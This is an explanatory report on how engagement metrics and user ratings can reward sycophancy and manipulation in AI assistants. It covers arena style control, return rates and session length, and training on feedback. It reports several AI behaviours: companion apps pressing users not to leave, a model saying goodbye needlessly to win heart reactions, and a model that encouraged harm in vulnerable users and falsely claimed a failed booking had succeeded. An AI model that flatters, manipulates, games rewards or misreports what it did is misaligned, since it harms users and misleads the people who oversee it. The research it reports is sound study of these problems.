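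In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. The researchers had asked about ambiguous situations, so the critical chatbot may have been unfair to some participants, whose lower quality ratings could have been accurate. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes because the Reddit community had already judged them, although its verdicts may reflect its members' norms.

The experiments measured all outcomes in a single sitting, and participants only reported how willing they were to return, so the results do not show whether they would have come back. They do show that flattery can raise immediate ratings while worsening people's judgment, at least compared with consistent disapproval.

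### Public arenas and style control

Visitors to a public arena do not know which models they are comparing, so a company's reputation cannot sway their votes, but the style of a reply can. Voters tend to favor longer answers, and headings, bullet points and bold text may add to the effect. A long answer is sometimes better because it covers more, but it can also look thorough to someone who has not checked what it says.

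In August 2024, the researchers who run Chatbot Arena introduced a correction called style control. Arena rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B)).

Style control adds terms for differences in length and formatting to the difference in strength. The analysis estimates the effect of style and each model's strength together, from the same votes.

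Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A always writes twice as much. The difference in length as a share of the combined length is (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or about 0.33. If the estimated weight on length is 1, A wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.33), or about 58%, of the votes. An ordinary ranking would therefore place A above B, while a ranking with style control adjusts for length and places them equally.

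When the arena's researchers applied the method to real votes, length had by far the largest effect of any feature they included. Some smaller models with a wordy style, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The release of Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a ranking can depend on manner. Meta announced that its Maverick model had scored 1417 in the arena, which put it second. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released for developers to download. The experimental version wrote long, enthusiastic replies with many emoji. The arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human preferences. The downloadable version ranked around thirtieth when the arena tested it.

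Voters genuinely liked the experimental version's replies, which explains its rank without any tampering. The mistake was to treat that rank as evidence about a different model. A company can make the same mistake with its own product if it changes the tone or system prompt after an A/B test and keeps quoting the old win rate.

The arena made style control the default for its main ranking in 2025. Its researchers also published an experimental adjustment for emotional tone and emoji use. These corrections make it harder for a model to climb the ranking by formatting alone, but they leave two problems for anyone interested in sycophancy.

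Correcting votes for length can remove too much. If a model writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, some of the advantage that seems to come from length comes from substance. The votes alone cannot separate the two, but an experiment could, by giving users a long and a short version of the same content.

The other is that formatting does not show whether a reply agrees with the user. "Yes, you were right to cut him off" and "No, you should call him" are about the same length and need no bullet points, so a style-controlled ranking would still count a vote for the first over the second as evidence of a stronger model. Controlling for sentiment would not fix this, since a reply can disagree kindly or agree in a flat tone. To adjust for sycophancy, an analyst would need to know whether each reply agreed with the user and whether the user was right.

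### When people want support

Some users want reassurance and know that they are getting it. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort rather than a balanced review of how they handled the funeral. A high rating for a comforting reply would then be accurate, and it would be presumptuous to call it a mistake.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) drew on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit and found both enthusiasm for sycophantic replies and irritation with them. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies on purpose. Others complained that praise at the start of every answer wasted their time. One user tested ChatGPT with weak business ideas and found that it supported them regardless of merit. Another complained that it fed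 their health anxiety by providing illness statistics without question.

These posts show that some people can recognize flattery, but not how many. Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to sycophancy, so they were likely to find people who had already noticed it. Users who accepted the praise as fair would have had less reason to post.

The objection is strongest when the user has asked for comfort and the reply doesn't change their beliefs about the facts, and weaker when the user has asked for a judgment. A person who asks "Was I wrong?" wants the answer to depend on what happened. If the assistant would have said "no" whatever the person had done, the person has mistaken support for an assessment. The participants who described a partisan chatbot as objective seem to have made this mistake, so their ratings are poor evidence that they knowingly preferred support to candor.

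Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, and they say that higher approval for the flagged conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A thumbs-up does not record what kind of deference the user was approving. The user who asked the assistant to decide whether to eat or keep working knew exactly what they were delegating, whereas a user who trusts its account of a partner's motives is relying on a claim about something neither of them can observe.

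The experiment that varied tone helps to separate a preference for warmth from the effect of being misled. A warm style by itself had no significant effect on how participants rated the reply's quality, whether they wanted to use the chatbot again, how right they felt, or how willing they were to make amends. The chatbot's verdict affected all four measures. In that setting, participants rewarded being told they were right whether or not the reply sounded friendly, so making the flattering reply colder would not have protected their judgment.

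A correction can also be polite. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine making choices such as eating a large pizza or watering the garden with a hose. A chatbot then suggested an alternative. People felt more anger and more threat to their freedom when the suggestion was blunt ("You should not...") than when it was polite. The polite version was also generally the most persuasive. This suggests that an honest assistant can lose less approval by disagreeing politely, though the choices were imaginary and the stakes low, so the result may not carry over to a bitter family dispute.

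In the invented example, if more tactful corrections raised the honest model's approval rate among mistaken users from 50% to 65%, its overall rate would rise from 77% to 78.5%. That would halve the gap with the flattering model without hiding any mistakes from users. The flattering model would still score higher, and tact might not improve other metrics. Participants in the study by Cox and colleagues found the polite chatbot unsurprising and unengaging, and were more surprised and amused by one that revealed its disapproval through hesitations and apparent slips of the tongue.

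## Reading return rates and session length

Return rates and session length measure what people do rather than what they say they like. But people sometimes stay in a conversation longer than they want to, and their reasons for returning may have little to do with how well the assistant served them last time. These are different problems, so evidence against one metric doesn't necessarily count against the other.

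### Why sessions get longer

If the average session grows from ten messages to twelve after a model update, the increase could have several causes that the message count alone can't distinguish. The assistant may be giving richer help, so that a user who asked for one recipe goes on to plan a week of meals. It may be taking longer to help, so that the user needs three attempts to get a recipe without nuts. Or it may have become harder to leave, because every reply ends with a question that seems to call for an answer.

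A session can run long because a chatbot pads the interaction or keeps prompting the user to reply. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people perceive manipulative design in language models, includes a scenario on "interaction padding" in which a software engineer asks an assistant for help with a Python function. Padding would make the session longer and leave the engineer no better off. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) collected accounts from users of AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, who reported that their companions ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion that he felt down, talked it over and said that her words had made him feel better. The companion asked what sort of better he felt and offered to sweet-talk him for a while.

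### OpenAI's case for counting return visits

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on August 4, about three months after the GPT-4o rollback, treats return rates and session length differently. The company says that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

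OpenAI gives only that short reason, but one can build a good argument on it. A long session results from many small decisions made mid-conversation, when a well-placed question can hold a person's attention. To return, a person has to think of the assistant again the next day or week and choose it over a search engine, a colleague or a rival chatbot. By then the person may also know whether the last answer helped, such as whether the code ran or the boss agreed to the raise. Thumbs ratings miss this information because users give them too early. A flattering assistant that gave bad advice should therefore lose users even if it collected good ratings.

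The business model adds some support. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to stay subscribed. Under a flat subscription, the company earns nothing extra from a longer chat and has to pay for the computing, but it does gain if people keep subscribing. This part of the argument would be weaker for a service that showed advertisements during chats.

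### How worse search results produced more searches

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant relative to the results. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by their long-term goals.

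To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

In the research on Bing's A/B tests, a session started with a query and ended after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version is better, because the company sets that number when it divides people into groups. Queries per session is hard to interpret, since it can rise because people are struggling and fall because they have given up. The researchers wanted it to be low, as long as people had completed their tasks. They wanted sessions per user to rise, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often, and made it a key part of Bing's criterion for judging its tests.

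Queries per visit can rise while the number of visits falls. In a hypothetical example, a person visits ten times a month and makes two queries each time, for a total of 20. If poor results raise this to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises by 10%, to 22. If frustration later cuts the number of visits to eight, the total falls to 17.6. A company that ended its test before visits fell would see only the increase.

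The bug shows that query counts can mislead, but Kohavi and colleagues don't report what happened to sessions per user in that test. Another bug gives better evidence that people remember poor service. It gave users what the researchers call a really bad experience, and three months later the affected groups had not fully returned to their earlier levels. This supports OpenAI's view that return visits contain information about quality. It also means a company that reuses the same groups of users for its next test may measure the effects of the previous one.

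Small changes in sessions per user are also hard to detect in a small rollout. A longer test gives a more precise estimate of many metrics, but Kohavi and colleagues found that it hardly shrank the margin of error around the percentage change in sessions per user, because the differences between users grew along with the sample. To detect a small change, a company therefore needs more users per day, and extending a two-week test to four weeks may not help.

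The Bing case also offers only limited support for OpenAI because people usually know when a search has failed. Someone who wants a bus timetable and gets a page about bus history isn't satisfied, and may try another search engine next time. Kohavi and colleagues could therefore treat satisfaction as a sign of good service. Satisfaction is less reliable evidence of good service from an assistant, because someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may be very satisfied with unearned praise.

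### A model of users who stay too long

A company may choose the wrong metric even if it wants to help its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model of a platform that aims only to benefit users but can observe only their behavior. The paper compares the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

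In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The researchers wrote it for feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits a conversation if each item in the feed becomes an exchange with an assistant. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an exchange while the user still has something to gain.
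- *W* is the cost of an exchange, meaning the value of whatever the user could have done instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each useful exchange, that the user still has something to gain from another.
- *p* is the probability that a reply appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user carries on without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit begins with a useful phase, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) exchanges on average. The user would then like to leave, but stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) exchanges on average because the impulsive self keeps responding. These extra exchanges cost time and bring no benefit. Adding the two phases gives

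average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so a visit includes five useful exchanges on average. The table shows what happens if the company changes only the moreishness of the replies.

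| Moreishness (*p*) | Average exchanges per visit | Average net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the point where the user gains nothing from them. A company that kept adjusting its assistant to lengthen sessions would see them grow steadily until its users suddenly quit. In another version of the model, where more moreish content is also more valuable, session length and benefit can rise together at first, but the longest sessions still leave the user with no net benefit.

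Session length alone can't show which kind of change has taken place. If the company had instead made the assistant useful for longer, by raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.875 with no moreishness, the average visit would also have lasted eight exchanges, but the net benefit would have been 8 rather than 2.

The researchers' more general result covers any set of designs a company might choose from. If the design with the longest sessions isn't the one that benefits users most, it must be more moreish than the better design, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. An assistant that helps slowly fits the second description. It might spread its explanation over ten exchanges worth 1.3 units each, where five exchanges worth 2 units each would have done. Sessions would double in length while the net benefit fell from 5 to 3, even though nothing had tempted the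 user to stay. If no design is very moreish and all give about the same value per exchange, the design with the longest sessions gives close to the greatest benefit.

An assistant could be more or less moreish than a feed. Its users have to write the next message, which gives them a moment to reconsider. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive self, but that previews of the options can reactivate it. A reply that ends by offering a tempting next step may work like such a preview.

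### What a return visit leaves open

The model gives OpenAI's position some theoretical support because the reflective self decides whether to visit. Suppose that half of the users have better things to do, so each exchange takes time worth 1.5 units to them instead of 1. With no moreishness, they gain 2.5 units per visit. If moreishness rises to 0.75, three unwanted exchanges take time worth another 4.5 units, and these users stop coming because they would now lose 2 units per visit. The average session among the remaining users has grown from five exchanges to eight, but half of the users have left. Counting returning users would reveal this problem to a team that had taken the longer sessions as good news. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how many people use a platform as well as how long they stay.

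The other half still return every time, even though their benefit has dropped from 5 units to 2, because 2 is better than nothing. Their return rate would therefore not reveal the drop. A visit shows only that the user expected it to be better than the alternatives, which is a low standard for people whose alternatives are poor. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support at least once a week. Many had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it. They valued the immediate, nonjudgmental replies, but some kept using the assistants despite worrying about dependency and one-sided validation. Someone in that position may be right to return, but the visit would still be weak evidence that the assistant serves them well.

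The model also depends on users accurately estimating what they gain from a visit, and flattery distorts those estimates. A man whose assistant wrongly tells him he was right in a family quarrel may count the reply as a benefit. If the quarrel then gets worse, he may blame his sister and return to the assistant for more advice. The delay before a return visit helps only if he discovers that the advice was bad and connects it with the outcome. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattered participants likewise said they were more willing to use the chatbot again.

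Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out habit. Its users don't change over time, whereas someone who has opened an assistant every morning for a month may open it again without considering whether to. Dependence goes beyond habit because the person feels less able to write a difficult email or make a decision alone. It can develop without anyone intending it. Vecchione and colleagues found that most of their participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. A launch team would see a dependent person as a loyal user who was visiting more often. Heavy use is also associated with loneliness, though which causes the other is a separate question.

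People also return for the more ordinary reason that the first answer didn't work. If a company counts a session as over after 30 minutes of inactivity, as Bing did, someone who gets bad router instructions at noon and tries again at two o'clock has made two visits. Such failures can raise the return rate within a week, just as the bug raised the number of queries, even though they should drive people away over a month.

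An assistant can also invite people back. One student in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told his AI companion he was leaving for school, and it said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) uses an established definition of "attention-capture" designs, which covers maximizing daily visits as well as time spent against a person's will. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behavior in AI, has a grader check an assistant's replies for attempts to bring the user back, such as leaving topics open for next time, making the user feel guilty for being away, and asking the user to try something and report back. A request to report back might be good practice in physiotherapy but pointless after a question about train times, so the grader has to judge whether it goes beyond what the user asked for.

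Return rate is better evidence of usefulness than session length is, because people have to choose the assistant again each time and can leave for good if it disappoints them. Return rate is much weaker as evidence of candor, because flattery, habit and invitations can also bring people back. HH's higher daily return rate, for example, was little evidence that it was candid.

The period over which a company counts returns also matters. Suppose 70% of users come back within a month under both the old model and the new one, but they now visit on twelve days instead of nine. The same share of people find the new model worth returning to, but they use it more often, which could mean new kinds of help or a stronger habit. OpenAI tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns, but treats all of them as signs of usefulness. Anderson and colleagues object that retention targets reward continued interaction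 even when less of it would be better, and that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation helped later on. In its August post, OpenAI promises better measures of long-term, real-world usefulness, which would address the second complaint.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The clearest experimental evidence that an AI system can prolong a conversation without pleasing the user concerns what happens when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

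De Freitas and colleagues then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and sent a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, the sixth app, gave no manipulative replies, so a companion doesn't have to behave this way. The audit can't show why the other five did, and the researchers leave open whether the companies optimized for it, wrote it into the prompts or produced it unintentionally in training.

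To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with a slightly different neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows the average results from both experiments.

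| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

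All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent after the most effective reply. It looks so large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds and three or four short messages.

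Someone reading a dashboard could easily mistake this effect for a modest improvement. The most effective reply lengthened the session by about 9%, counting the compulsory 15 minutes. If only 12% of users said goodbye and the rest were unaffected, average session length would rise by about 1%.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to send more messages after several of the other replies. The fun or pleasure participants said they had expected from continuing did not explain the extra chatting. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, three-quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as they might have done with a person.

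Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. Its effect was about the same after 5 minutes as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. After 15 minutes, expected enjoyment averaged 57 out of 100 with the manipulative reply and 58 with the neutral one, while curiosity averaged 68 and 52. People rated how they had felt just after the reply, so the ratings don't show whether anyone enjoyed the additional conversation.

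The last column of the table bears on OpenAI's position. If people act on their stated intentions, they would leave companions that grab, plead or demand an answer, and return rates would fall. But the reply that kept people longest caused no detectable increase in their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that adopted this reply and tracked both metrics could see longer sessions and steady return rates, and conclude that the change was good. This is only a projection from people's reactions to an imaginary app, since nobody in these experiments had a chance to come back on another day.

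### Do the results apply to general assistants?

De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps instead of general assistants such as ChatGPT because companion apps offer an emotional relationship and often earn more when people stay. The 37.4% figure therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for an assistant that people use for spreadsheets and travel plans. Many of its users probably close the window once they have what they need, so the assistant has no farewell to answer. The experiments also used paid participants, who had to say goodbye on cue to a chatbot they had just started using.

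The curiosity effect seems the most likely to carry over. It needed only five minutes of conversation, and an assistant could produce it at the end of any reply by hinting at a surprising fact. Pleas not to leave would seem stranger coming from a tool for checking contracts, and users would be more likely to complain about them.

There is some evidence that general assistants can be hard to leave, but it doesn't show how often they are. HH, which the tester thought was too eager to keep the conversation going, was a version of ChatGPT. Vecchione and colleagues followed people who all used general-purpose assistants, and they list weak mechanisms for ending a conversation among the features that sustained participants' reliance. But they recruited people who already used assistants for emotional support, so the findings apply best to that kind of use. A company that wants to know whether its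 own assistant is hard to leave would have to examine how it behaves when users thank it, say they are finished or say they need to sleep.

### Finding the reason for a rise

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inexpensive ways to learn why people stay. A company can ask users how long they had wanted to spend and compare the answers with the logs. In the example with eight exchanges per visit, people would say they had wanted five. It can also ask for a rating after each session and check whether satisfaction falls once sessions pass a certain length, which would suggest that the replies are moreish. These surveys detect unwanted time better than they detect flattery, because a flattered user may be pleased with the session and not want it to be shorter.

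Break reminders offer a behavioral test of whether people are staying in sessions too long. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing reminders during long ChatGPT sessions, asking whether it was a good time to stop. In the model, a reminder has little effect on someone who still has something to gain, but it gives someone continuing on impulse a chance to leave. If many people quit as soon as they see it, the company has reason to think they had already stayed too long. Some will leave because the reminder annoyed them, so the company should also check whether they had finished their tasks.

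| Metric that rises | What may have caused it | Observation that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | Richer help | Users complete more tasks or harder ones, and say afterward that they spent as long as they wanted. |
| Session length | Slower help | Users need more messages for the same task, and often rephrase a question or correct the assistant. |
| Session length | A conversation that is hard to leave | Messages continue after users say thanks or goodbye, and many users leave when a break reminder appears. |
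| Return rate | Usefulness | Users bring new tasks, and report days later that the earlier help worked. |
| Return rate | An unsolved problem | Users return within hours or days with the same question. |
| Return rate | Habit | Visits become more frequent without more completed tasks, and users say they would like to cut down. |
| Return rate | Dependence | Users bring decisions they used to make alone, and find it hard to manage when the assistant is unavailable. |
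| Return rate | Invitations from the assistant | Returns fall when the company removes invitations for a random group of users, while task success stays the same. |
| Return rate | A lack of alternatives | Users say that they would prefer another source of help but can't afford it or reach it. |

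## When the same feedback is used to train the model

When a company uses ratings, emoji reactions or return visits to train its assistant, good scores on them become weaker evidence of the assistant's character. A thumbs-up still shows that a user liked a reply. But a model trained to earn thumbs-up may have reached a high rate by helping users more or in some other way that earned thumbs-up.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) quotes the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart may not have written that sentence, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces the modern version to a 1996 work by Hoskin, and the main ideas to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. The wording is also too strong, because a measure can lose only part of its value.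 But *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier proof that, whatever the true goal, no non-trivial stand-in for it is guaranteed to resist gaming. A company therefore has to find out how much training has distorted its own metric.

### Why selection can favor flattery

Suppose that a model's average rating depends on two things:

score = help + flattery effect.

A company first compares several models that it built without using ratings. The models differ a lot in ability and little in manner, so the points they earn for help have a standard deviation of 2, and the points they earn for flattery have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two vary independently, help accounts for 4 / (4 + 0.25), or 94%, of the variance in scores, so a higher score is good evidence that a model is more helpful.

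The company next makes many variants of one model and keeps the variant with the highest score. The variants share most of their knowledge, so help has a standard deviation of only 1 point. Manner is easier to change, so flattery has a standard deviation of 2 points. Help now accounts for 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance. The table shows the chosen variant's average lead over a typical variant, assuming help and flattery both follow a bell curve. The last column assumes that each point gained through flattery reduces users' real benefit by half a point.

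| Variants compared | Lead in score | Part due to help | Part due to flattery | Change in real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | −1.12 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | −1.45 |

The highest-scoring variant is more helpful than a typical one, but it flatters users so much more that they are worse off. A wider search raises the score and makes users even worse off. If the variants had differed mainly in helpfulness, the same procedure would have improved the assistant, so the outcome depends on whether helpfulness or flattery is easier to change.

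Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of pressure. It can also produce behavior that no earlier model showed, so a metric that was reliable for earlier models may not be reliable for the new one.

### The loop from ratings to training and back

Users can't rate every reply that a model writes during training, so a company fits a preference model to a sample of their ratings or choices. One common method uses the Bradley–Terry formula behind arena rankings, but scores individual replies instead of whole models. The company adjusts the preference model until it tends to score chosen replies above rejected ones. It then trains the assistant to write replies with high scores and tests the new version on users, whose reactions supply data for the next round.

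The A/B test at the end can reveal when the assistant has learned to exploit the preference model's errors about what users like, because users will respond less warmly than predicted. But if users do prefer flattery, the preference model will predict this correctly, the assistant will flatter them, and the test will show an improvement.

Meta caught a detectable mistake while developing its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, which Meta openly optimized for engagement. Paid annotators supplied the main preference data by choosing the more engaging of two replies. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each of eight new versions. Seven increased both how regularly people used the characters (by up to 8.8%) and how much they used them (by up to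 19.4%).

Version 12 was the exception. The preference model favored its replies over the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In the live test, regularity of use hardly changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to overuse emoji. Meta concluded that it had optimized too strongly for an imperfect preference model. It kept predicted win rates below 65% for the next three versions, which showed gains again.

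That limit protects Meta from misjudging what users like, but it can't detect flattery that users like. The main quality measures that Nie and colleagues list include wrongful refusals, preachy tone and emoji, but not sycophancy. They count a rise in the share of replies with positive sentiment, from about 45% to 60% over the project, as an improvement, although it could reflect warmer conversation, more flattery or both.

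### Training for "love" reactions

In another Meta project, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained directly on a user reaction, the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They chose it partly because a rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of that user being active one to two weeks later, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

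About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a small model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to receive one. They then checked its predictions for ten chat models that Meta had not trained directly for hearts. The average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in users' hearts in A/B tests.

Next, they trained three versions of Meta's Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts differed between versions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The helpfulness score in the table comes from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences.

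| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were so rare that the 28% increase amounted to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain, about 0.7% to 19%, is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts from the same user as independent.

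The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designers intended. Users often give a heart as they end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version, but an example from the version with less weight on hearts looks similar: the model answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

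Farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. If the extra farewells earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about two percentage points of the 28% increase. Tone probably mattered more. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers could find the farewells by counting a word, but undeserved praise would be harder to count. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it offered little protection against false replies that users liked.

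Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One would expect training for longer sessions to have the opposite effect. A company that looked only for attempts to prolong conversations could miss the side effects of training for hearts.

### When only a few users reward harm

The heart experiment reports average reactions, but a model can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama 3 model in repeated rounds on ratings from other language models that played the users.

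The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, or political opinions. At first, all of them gave ratings that the model could exploit. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also learned to say it had booked a ticket when the booking tool had failed, because the users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

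In the emotional-support setting, the researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice. It used details in users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart, and could still do so when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible. Training favored this distinction because only the 2% gave harmful encouragement good ratings.

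An average would make this look harmless. Suppose approval rises from 20% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else. Overall approval rises by 1.4 points, which a launch team could take for a small improvement. A random panel of 50 testers would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Expert testers might also never see the behavior if they come across as independent. In the 2% experiment, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

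Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their results therefore can't show how often commercial assistants do this, but they do show that sensible ratings from most users aren't enough to rule it out. An assistant can treat a user differently only if it has some information about that user, which it could get from a memory of past conversations.

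### Selection without retraining

A company can influence an assistant's behavior without retraining the assistant. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this on Chai, a companion app that De Freitas and colleagues later audited. They trained a separate model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation after a reply, whether the user would ask for a different reply, or both. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies for each turn, and the app showed the one with the best prediction.

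The researchers compared these versions with the unassisted chatbot over 30 days. Selecting replies that kept the conversation going made the average conversation 23.6% longer and increased the share of users active on day 30 by 12.1%. Selecting replies that users were unlikely to replace made conversations only 3.6% longer but increased that share by 24.7%. Combining the two goals made conversations 16.8% longer and increased the share by 30.3%. In other tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

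The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' warning that session length is a poor target even for a company that wants people to come back. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 points, so the difference between the two best versions could be due to chance. The paper is also a draft with some figures missing, and it doesn't measure whether users were better off.

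In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) applied selection to the system prompt of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. In each of eight cycles, AI agents studied recent conversations and wrote up to three revised prompts. Clinicians reviewed the revisions, and the company then tested them against the current prompt for about 48 hours. It adopted the prompt that passed its safety checks and most increased the share of users who returned the next day. A revised prompt won in seven of the cycles.

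Multiplying the measured gains together gives an increase of 29.4%. A statistical correction for the "winner's curse" lowers this estimate to 13.2%, or about 1.8% for each new winner. A prompt can win partly because its test group happened to return more often, so a winner's measured gain is usually too high. Only two of the eight cycles gave a result that passed the company's 95% threshold on its own.

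One can add this effect to the earlier formula:

score = help + flattery effect + luck.

Choosing the prompt with the highest score favors help, flattery and luck. A second test would remove most of the luck, because a prompt that was lucky once is unlikely to be equally lucky again, but the flattery would still raise the score. Repeating the test or correcting for the winner's curse therefore gives a better estimate of the metric, but doesn't show how much of it comes from help.

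Repeated selection also raises scores more than a single round does. In the example with normally distributed scores, the best of 32 variants scores about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the company instead makes four variants of the current winner in each of eight rounds, it still tests 32 variants, but the total gain is about 8.2 standard deviations on average. This assumes that each new set varies as widely as the first, which may not stay true for long with real assistants.

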